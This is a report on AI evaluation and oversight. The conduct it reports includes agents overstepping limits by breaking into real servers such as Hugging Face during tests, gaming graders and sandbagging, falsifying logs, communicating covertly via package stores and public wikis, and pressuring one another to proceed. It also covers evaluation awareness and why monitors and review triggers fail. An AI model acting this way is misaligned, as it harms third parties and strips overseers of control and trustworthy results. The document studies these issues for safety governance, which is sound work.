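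OpenAI's response was more worrying than the harm. Its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until staff ended it by hand. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the attempt, but the network restrictions failed to prevent it. Unlike in May, the training signal had correctly penalised the behaviour, yet the agent still tried it. OpenAI abandoned that model and paused training of its most capable ones. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security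 overhaul* (2026).

### Incidents during testing

In late June OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full skill, it had switched off the filters it uses for customers. There were 198 problems that none of its models had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up on them.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Heavy use by the agents brought the store down on 4 July. OpenAI then removed the access the agents had gained, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

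Agents were back on the internet the next day, and some inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their problems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and took complete control of at least one. During the attack they also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials and some internal data. An OpenAI research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems. It reported no effect on its customers' data.

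Most of the agents involved already had the answer to their problem. They had read about the test online and believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answer, so they kept looking for a solution that would pass. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents also drew each other into conduct that some of them had questioned. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites the exchange as an example of agents adopting each other's goals without enough suspicion.

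Outsiders have examined only part of this history. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for an independent analysis but limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the training runs in May and the first alerts in June.

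The attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that models had broken into the systems of three organisations, first in April. Anthropic started the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July.

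| Model | Runs | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the target was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then used a security company's credentials to enter more of its systems | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
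| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. According to an article in SC Media, Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed, including one at OpenAI, to the same fault in a single test scenario.

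Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, a fault in the model's goals or conduct. That is fair for the internal research model, which stopped when it understood where it was. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the company was real but never stopped because of it, although in two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

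On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. OpenAI described similar conduct by GPT-5.6 Sol in the institute's tests, including the use of an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. The testers had not explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do online, and the institute identified this as a possible contributing cause.

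### How common such incidents are

More cases came to light in September. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents working on a web research test had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). OpenAI also confirmed that 53 images from ChatGPT users had ended up on image-hosting sites. Its agents had also breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

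Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI models. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes both successful and unsuccessful attempts, in internal testing and real-world use. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*.

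A count of incidents means little without the number of runs and the kind of test. Anthropic's July review found real intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In tests where escaping the sandbox was the only way to complete the task, its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 100,000 such runs would produce 1,500 attempts, though possibly no successful escapes.

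### Would a test before release have helped?

After the July attack, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research and one of Stix's co-authors, wrote, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). He expects a capable, misaligned model to do harm during training or internal tests. Apollo's business is testing models, so it has an interest in earlier testing, but the incidents support part of his claim.

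A duty to test before release would not have covered the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Even if the duty had applied, it might not have prevented the attack, which took place during the kind of test the duty would require. Running ExploitGym in May with the same weak isolation might only have made the attack happen earlier.

Testing the customer version could even have falsely reassured reviewers. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall to less than 1% of its original level when they ran with its coding product's instructions and harness. It also believes its customer safeguards would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Both claims are OpenAI's own and were made in hindsight. If they are right, customers are much safer than Hugging Face was, and a reviewer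 who saw only the customer version would have had little reason to suspect what the research model was doing.

Someone who followed the training records would have had a better chance, because they showed the notes, the unauthorised internet access and the growing communication between agents weeks before the attack. One OpenAI team did see message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and responders investigated again in June, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not understand how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings as well as to notice them. An outside reviewer with the same records might have pressed for an answer, but would still have needed somebody at OpenAI to stop the run.

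Anthropic's three incidents came from the testing itself, mainly because the test machines were not isolated from the internet. No amount of reviewing Claude beforehand would have fixed that. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The UK institute, by contrast, had chosen to connect the models and could have set clearer limits on what they were allowed to do. In both cases, starting outside testing earlier would have meant more runs with unfinished models, and each run needs the same precautions.

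The September incident happened during training, some time before a pre-release test was due. Isolation failed there too, but rehearsing the emergency stop might have revealed that the stop did not work. Such a rehearsal is a review of how the developer handles the model, and the developer can arrange it before the model is finished.

Release still matters because it gives a model to many more people, some of whom want to do harm. If a test keeps a dangerous model from them, the harm it prevents doesn't appear in any count of incidents. The cases above also come disproportionately from cybersecurity tests, in which developers turn off safeguards and tell models to attack things, so they are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves while doing ordinary work for a developer's staff. They include no known theft of weights or misuse by an employee, but that is weak evidence that neither has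 happened, because such incidents can go unnoticed. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed.

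## What can a test of an unfinished model show?

The incidents of 2026 give reviewers good reason to examine models earlier, but an early test can understate the danger, because a checkpoint from the middle of training may lack the later training and tools that will make the model more capable. The test can also overstate the danger, because the checkpoint lacks the refusal training and filters that will restrict the released model.

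### Why an early test can miss a danger

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model achieves in a test and what it could achieve with better prompts, tools or training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, credits Apollo Research with the observation that models that fail when given only a question often succeed once testers add tools and a harness. A model may therefore fail a test because of the set-up. The set-up for an early checkpoint is likely to be poor, because the developer may not have built the product's harness yet and nobody has had long to learn what the model responds to.

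Outside testers get little time even near release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of testing for GPT-6 Astra. It reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

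Better prompts and more time cannot make up for training the model has not yet had. For example, DeepSeek-V3's failures on the running-total task did not show how well R1 would do after further training. Testers can fine-tune a checkpoint on a small set of examples to bring out skills it already has, but this is a poor substitute for the long reinforcement learning still to come.

Fine-tuning also helps against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied eleven models trained to hide their ability unless a prompt contained a password. They used as few as two to five pairs of examples to work out how a model's internal activity differed between honest and sandbagged answers, then set it to the honest value. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between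 honest and sandbagged scores, about as much as fine-tuning, without changing the model's weights. A correction worked out from school science questions also brought out hazardous knowledge the models were withholding.

These were small models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers knew what each one was hiding. The correction also depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging. A tester who only suspects that a new checkpoint is sandbagging would not know which of these causes to look for, and might have no honest answers to compare with the checkpoint's.

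There is little sign so far that sandbagging has spoiled real tests. Anthropic looked for it in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts of dangerous-capability tests on Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The transcripts came from two partly trained checkpoints, as well as the final checkpoint and a helpful-only version. Another Claude model graded them, a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones, and they found no explicit sandbagging. Staff also checked by hand some cases where the score had dropped sharply from an earlier checkpoint to a later one, a comparison that requires testing more than the final model. The transcript review would have missed a model that held back without leaving any trace in its transcript.

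### Why an early test can raise a false alarm

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint and found that it schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had encountered. It fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). Apollo did not think the checkpoint was capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming, but advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

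Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour. Its explanation, reproduced in *notes on claude 4 system card*, was that the checkpoint deferred to harmful instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), a severe flaw that later training had yet to fix. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts. Unfinished training can have stranger effects too. Willison quotes a passage about an early checkpoint that sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published research, probably because transcripts of that research were in its training data.

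Apollo's advice was reasonable for the checkpoint it had. Anyone deciding whether staff should use that checkpoint needed to know about the flaw, whatever Anthropic planned to do later. The result was too pessimistic about the released model only if the later training worked. In a comment reproduced in the forum post *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, one reader criticised Anthropic for not bringing Apollo back to test the final version. If the reader is right, the public has no Apollo test of the final version to compare with the earlier one.

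Missing refusals can also make a test overstate the danger, but whether they do depends partly on whose access the reviewer is worried about. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign, and reports that the helpful-only version remained well below the skill needed to do so by itself, while the fully trained model continued to refuse. Had the helpful-only version succeeded, the result would have overstated what an ordinary customer could do with the product, but not what a thief could do with the weights or an employee could do with an internal version that lacked safeguards.

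### Which results carry over to the final model

An early checkpoint's success on a capability test is better evidence about the final model than its failure. If the checkpoint can write a working exploit, the final model probably can too, since Baherwani and colleagues saw no loss of abilities once their models had acquired them. Refusal training may stop the model from using the skill on request, but someone who gets past the refusals can still use it. A failure shows only that the checkpoint did not succeed with the harness and budget used in the test.

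Results about alignment are less likely to hold after further training. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the released version of o3, the company's 2025 reasoning model, with a late checkpoint from the part of its training that aimed only at capabilities. One test put the model under pressure to falsify logs that showed a value above a required limit. The checkpoint misbehaved in 95.2% of samples and the released model in 0.7%. In another test, the model learned that a high score on a quiz would have an unwelcome consequence, such as developers removing its skills and not deploying it. The rate of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, rose from 1.7% in the checkpoint to 10.8% in the released model. A reviewer who saw only the checkpoint would have greatly overestimated how often the released model falsified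 logs and underestimated how often it sandbagged.

Some tendencies do persist through later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the way AI is discussed in pre-training data affects how aligned a model turns out to be, and that post-training weakens this effect without removing it. An early test could reveal such a tendency, but not how strong it would be at release.

Safeguard test results from an unfinished model hardly apply to the released one, because they depend on parts that the developer has not finished or even chosen. Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where a system prompt added safety instructions, than through the programming interface that other companies use, where it was tested without a system prompt. The weights were the same in both cases. An early checkpoint has neither the final weights nor the final system prompt.

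A developer may also add a safeguard in response to events after a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring access for some staff. These changes made any earlier test of the model's safeguards out of date.

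This is becoming a bigger problem for early clearance. For years developers justified releases by arguing that a model was too weak to do serious harm, and an early capability test could at least contribute to that argument. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described in January 2025 why researchers expected the argument to fail. Once a model can do dangerous things, its developer has to show that safeguards will prevent them, which is what an early test is least able to show.

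### How evaluation awareness grows during training

Alignment results also depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested. In a study published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI ran alignment tests on o3 checkpoints from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. They counted how often the model's written reasoning showed that it thought it was in an alignment test. The share rose from 2% to 20.6% over this stretch, although the training contained no alignment exercises. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

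In a March 2026 follow-up, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that the task itself does not mention. It increased on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in tests where the length of the reasoning barely changed. The incentive did matter. In one version of the quiz, a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in another, a score below it would. Awareness rose significantly during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly.

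The rise from 2% to 20.6% is limited evidence. It comes from one run of one model, though OpenAI has also seen verbalised metagaming increase in more recent runs, and it covers only what the model wrote down. The checkpoints did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked them directly, so the model may just have become more inclined to mention whether it was being tested. The growing awareness also did not make the checkpoints behave better, since their rate of misaligned actions fluctuated without a significant net change. In the released o3, however, such reasoning did affect how often the model misbehaved.

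Newer models show more awareness of being tested. The share of cases in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% early in training to 80% later, according to the summary in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). *EvalDetectBench* also compared 12 models. Each read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions about which kind it was reading. A model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors.

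Such a score can partly reflect the transcripts the models are shown. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in the models' answers depended on which AI model had written the real-use transcripts. Every judge found those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. The researchers corrected for this, but their method still measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would think of the possibility unprompted.

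System cards from 2026 address that second question. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Claude Opus 4.8 also mentioned it more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did, although one automated test suggested the opposite, as Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8*.

A model that doesn't mention the test may still have recognised it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau studied six open models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test. The probe's result for a prompt had almost no relation to whether the model mentioned a test. For the Olmo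 3 models, which have public checkpoints, the probe worked to some extent after pre-training alone, improved with the first round of post-training and then levelled off. Test questions and casual chat differ in style as well as purpose, so the probe may also have detected differences in style.

An early checkpoint can therefore detect signs that it is being tested, but it may be less likely to change its behavior in response, which gives an early alignment test one advantage over a late one. Awareness of testing can make a late test worthless. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because its outputs mentioned being tested so often.

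One response is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that imitates a developer's internal coding environment. Models could not reliably distinguish real tasks run through the harness from the original records, though the scenarios written to tempt a model into sabotage were still somewhat recognisable as tests. UK AISI, the government institute that did the work, found no sabotage of research by three Claude models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success.

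### What an early test can see

In the log-falsification tests of o3, misbehaviour almost disappeared between the late checkpoint and release, and metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI's researchers could not yet tell which. Somebody who tested only the released model would have seen an almost perfect result and had no reason to ask what caused it.

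Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can escape detection in the final checkpoint if it chooses well when to act and testers cannot follow its reasoning. Earlier in training, it may still be clumsy, or its reasoning may still be readable. Developers can also make detection harder when they add training data to correct worrying reasoning, because they may remove the sign without removing the cause. After many rounds of these corrections, a clean final test is partly a result of them.

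Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to see during training. It cannot check, because nobody has yet observed a coherent schemer emerge outside an experiment. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments itself. The argument is stronger for reward-seeking, a related tendency that researchers have measured at several checkpoints.

A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader rewards, even if its user or developer wants something else. To measure this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of the same checkpoint on invented documents. In the documents for one copy, the grader prefers a certain way of writing a loop in code and the developer's leadership prefers another. The documents for the second copy reverse the two preferences. The measure is:

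grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the grader's preferred style) − (how often the second copy uses that same style, which its grader dislikes)

For example, if the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that wrote code in its usual way regardless of its grader would have a gap near zero. To check the method, the researchers applied it to an open OpenAI model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The model's gap was 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

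Across checkpoints from o3's capability training, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. The model's honesty depended little on what it believed the grader wanted at the early checkpoint, but strongly at the late one. A late checkpoint that believed graders rewarded honesty could therefore have passed an honesty test without being reliably honest. Testing only the late checkpoint could not have shown that this dependence grew during training. These checkpoints had had no safety training, so the experiment does not show how much of the tendency remained in the released o3.

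Even a sound assessment covers only the danger it was designed to find. On 9 July 2026 Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reported that Apollo had compared GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. Two days later agents, some of them running on that model, began breaking into Hugging Face. This does not contradict Apollo's finding, because the agents seem to have been trying to satisfy a scoring program. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for any very long-term goal. But readers would have been badly wrong to take Apollo's finding as evidence that the model was safe in general.

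### Alarms and clearances

How much a test result should change a reviewer's mind depends on how often the test misses runs that end in a dangerous model and how often it flags runs that don't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of training runs end in a dangerous model, and that an early test flags half of those runs and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 runs, the test flags 100 of the 200 that end in a dangerous model and 80 of the other 800. A dangerous model therefore results from 100 of the 180 flagged runs, or about 56%, and from 100 of the 820 runs that pass, or about 12%.

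So a flag nearly triples the reviewer's 20% estimate of the danger, while a pass lowers it only to 12%. The table, also with invented numbers, shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change from the example | Chance of danger before the test | After a pass | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 12% | 56% |
| The test flags 93% of dangerous runs | 20% | 2% | 70% |
| The test flags 40% of harmless runs | 20% | 17% | 24% |
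| Only 2% of runs are dangerous | 2% | 1% | 9% |

To bring the chance down to 2%, the test would have to catch about 93% of the runs that end in a dangerous model, including those where the danger appears only after the test. Weak elicitation and missing post-training make that unlikely. Missing refusal training can also cause false alarms, because the checkpoint will attempt anything. If the test flags 40% of harmless runs for this reason, a flag is almost no evidence of danger. Testers can reduce these false alarms by recording whether a checkpoint succeeded because it was skilled or only because nobody had yet trained it to refuse.

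A second test that uses different methods, or is run by a different group, is more useful than a repeat of the first. If the two tests' errors were independent, passing both would lower the chance from 20% to about 7%. If the second test used the same scenarios and missed the same models, the chance would stay at about 12%, where it was after the first pass.

For alignment, the most important number in the example is how reliably a test would catch a misaligned model, and it is also the hardest to find out. Alexa Pan analyzed this question for pre-deployment alignment assessments in July 2026. Developers can get part of an answer by planting misaligned models and seeing whether auditors find them. Anthropic did this with models it had trained to sabotage the company openly, in a January 2026 study listed on its *Alignment Science Blog* as *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*.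 The result is encouraging, but an open saboteur is easier to catch than one that waits for a safe moment, and an early checkpoint may not yet have the tendency that the auditors are looking for.

Real incidents can also outweigh clean test results. Anthropic has raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its August 2026 risk report attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

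Early tests are therefore more useful for raising concerns than for ruling them out. A 56% chance that a model is dangerous is too uncertain to conclude that it is, but it justifies tighter isolation, a longer test with better elicitation, and another test at the next checkpoint. A 12% chance is too high to justify relaxing safeguards or skipping a later test. The exception is for specific capabilities. If testers have fine-tuned a helpful-only checkpoint, given it good tools and still found it far short of a dangerous skill, staff can reasonably use that checkpoint without special precautions against that skill. This no longer applies once the developer trains the model further or gives it a much better harness.

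## When is a model finished enough to review?

A rule that requires review has to specify when the duty starts, because early test results go out of date as the model changes. A developer can always add another round of training, so no technical point marks a model as finished. Whoever writes the rule has to choose a trigger, and every option fails in some cases.

### Seven possible triggers

A duty to open a model to review could start when training compute passes a fixed number of operations, when the model reaches a set score on a capability test, or when it does much better than the last model outsiders reviewed. Reviewers could also come, say, every three months and examine the developer's best model, whatever its state. The other possible triggers are the model's first internal use with tools, the freezing of a release candidate (the version the developer has stopped changing and plans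 to release unless testing finds a problem), and release.

The table compares the triggers by whether each one comes before the harm, whether outsiders can observe it, whether a developer can avoid it by relabelling the same model or activity (for example, calling a release a "preview"), and how many harmless models it covers.

| Trigger | Before the harm? | Can outsiders observe it? | Can relabelling avoid it? | Harmless models caught |
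|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually, since it falls within pre-training | Partly: they can see large data centres but not single runs | Hard, though some strong models stay under the line | Few at first, more as computing gets cheaper |
| Capability score | Yes, if the developer tests often | No | Yes, with a weak harness or small budget | Few, if the test measures a real hazard |
| Jump over the last reviewed model | Yes, if the developer tests often | No | Yes, by choosing a flattering comparison | Few |
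| Calendar interval | Only by luck | Yes | Hard, but a developer could leave a model off the list | Many |
| First internal use with tools | Before most staff use, but after theft becomes possible | No | Yes, by calling the work research or testing | Many |
| Frozen release candidate | Before misuse by customers only | Only if the developer announces it | Yes, by keeping the model a prototype | Many |
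| Release | No | Yes, if it is public | Partly, by calling it a pilot or preview | Many |

The early events happen inside the company, so outsiders can't see them as easily as the late ones. Compute is a partial exception because large training runs need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Calendar dates are another because everyone knows them in advance.

If reviews follow a fixed calendar, a model can become dangerous just after one ends. The risk of waiting for the next review depends on how fast capabilities grow. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives UK AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best model would complete tasks about 1.6 times as long after three months, 2.4 times as long after six and almost six times as long after a year. The next two models AISI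 tested exceeded the trend, so a yearly review looks far too slow for cyber skills.

A review triggered by first internal use with tools can come too late. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet during training, before anyone had put the model to practical use. If a rule counted training and testing as use, review would come before nearly all the harm a model can do by its own actions. But the rule would also cover almost every agent a developer trains, including small ones that could not hurt anyone.

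Even release can happen in stages. The forum post *Staged release* describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, starting with a 124-million-parameter version in February and ending with the full 1.5-billion-parameter version in November. For models offered as a service, staged release has no precise definition. It can mean offering a weaker version first, admitting only a few users, or leaving out features such as fine-tuning. A rule that applies from release has to specify which of these steps counts, or people will argue about it as they did about when Anthropic "publicly deployed" Mythos Preview.

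Some models are never released publicly. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions two internal models from its latest risk report that it has no plans to release publicly. If review started only at release, or once there was a release candidate, it would miss both models unless Anthropic changed its plans.

### How the compute trigger works

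The usual estimate of the compute in a pre-training run is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, so the formula should count only the active parameters.

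Take a model with 2 × 10^11 (200 billion) active parameters and 2 × 10^13 (20 trillion) training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

If the trigger is 10^25 operations, the run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations crosses it about 42% of the way through, after about 8.3 trillion tokens. At that point the model has had no post-training and probably has no users. The developer chose the size of the run before starting, so it can predict the crossing and could notify reviewers weeks ahead, which is more warning than any other trigger based on the model itself gives.

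An outsider would find this calculation harder. Someone who knew only the model's total parameter count, one trillion, and used it in the formula would get 1.2 × 10^26, five times the correct figure.

Where the threshold is set matters even more than how accurate the estimate is. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name compute thresholds. The thresholds for banning training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The example run would cross the lowest of these after about 4% of its tokens and would never reach the highest. The lowest threshold for licensing or monitoring is 10^22 operations, which the run would cross after 0.04% of its tokens, when the model could barely write a sentence.

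Compute does well on two of the four tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that using compute places a light burden on industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Compute is also partly visible. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a data centre big enough for frontier training cannot be hidden from satellites and power-grid monitoring. The same paper examines how developers might evade detection by spreading a run over many smaller sites, and recommends countering this with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection. Even when outsiders can see a data centre, they cannot tell from that which model is training inside it or how far the run has got.

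### What compute misses

The main weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures the developer's input, and the same input produces more capable models each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews this problem. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of skill. A developer can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers, to get comparable abilities with much less compute. A fixed threshold therefore becomes less accurate over time, because cheaper computing pushes a growing number of ordinary models over it while better methods let a growing number of dangerous ones stay under it.

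Later training adds little to total compute even when it changes the model a great deal. According to the same review, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Suppose a developer stops pre-training at 9.8 × 10^24 operations and uses another 1% for fine-tuning. The total is about 9.9 × 10^24, still below 10^25, although the model may have gone from continuing passages of text to using tools. Long reinforcement learning takes more compute, but a developer close to the threshold could plan for that and stay below it.

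One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* closes this gap by adding a separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training. For the 200-billion-parameter example, that is about 0.4% of the pre-training compute, so even modest fine-tuning could exceed it. The limit would therefore also catch many harmless adaptations.

Training compute also leaves out everything that happens when somebody runs the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches a duty to inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute:

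a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If training and inference compute were weighted equally, using ten times more compute to run a model would count as much as using ten times more to train it. This is closer to how reasoning models behave. But unlike training compute, inference compute isn't fixed when training ends, because users choose how much to use for each task. A regulator would have to assume a maximum amount, which a rich attacker or someone who stole the model could exceed.

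A compute threshold helps identify early which developers to watch, but it is a poor guide to which of their checkpoints to review because it doesn't measure a model's skills, harness, tendencies or safeguards.

### Scores that depend on the harness

A capability score measures what compute only approximates, but it needs a fixed test. Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how much the score depends on the test's set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives results for two set-ups, or harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses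 long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If a rule required review at a score of 80%, Astra would trigger it at every setting with one harness and at none with the other. A developer could avoid review by running the standard test at low effort and truthfully reporting 17.5%. Cost would not explain the lower scores, because the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

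A trigger based on jumps in score faces the same difficulty twice, because it needs two scores. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage did too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The jump was therefore about 55 points on the same harness and 92 as reported. Some improvement had also been available earlier without a new model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the gain from turning on retained reasoning and condensed conversations for Sol.

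People who test for hazards face the same choice, though ARC-AGI-3 itself does not measure a hazard. AISI limits each of its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can manage. A rule based on jumps needs a fixed, modest set-up like this one, while a rule based on an absolute level of danger needs the best harness anyone is likely to build. ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of result, and a regulator could require both.

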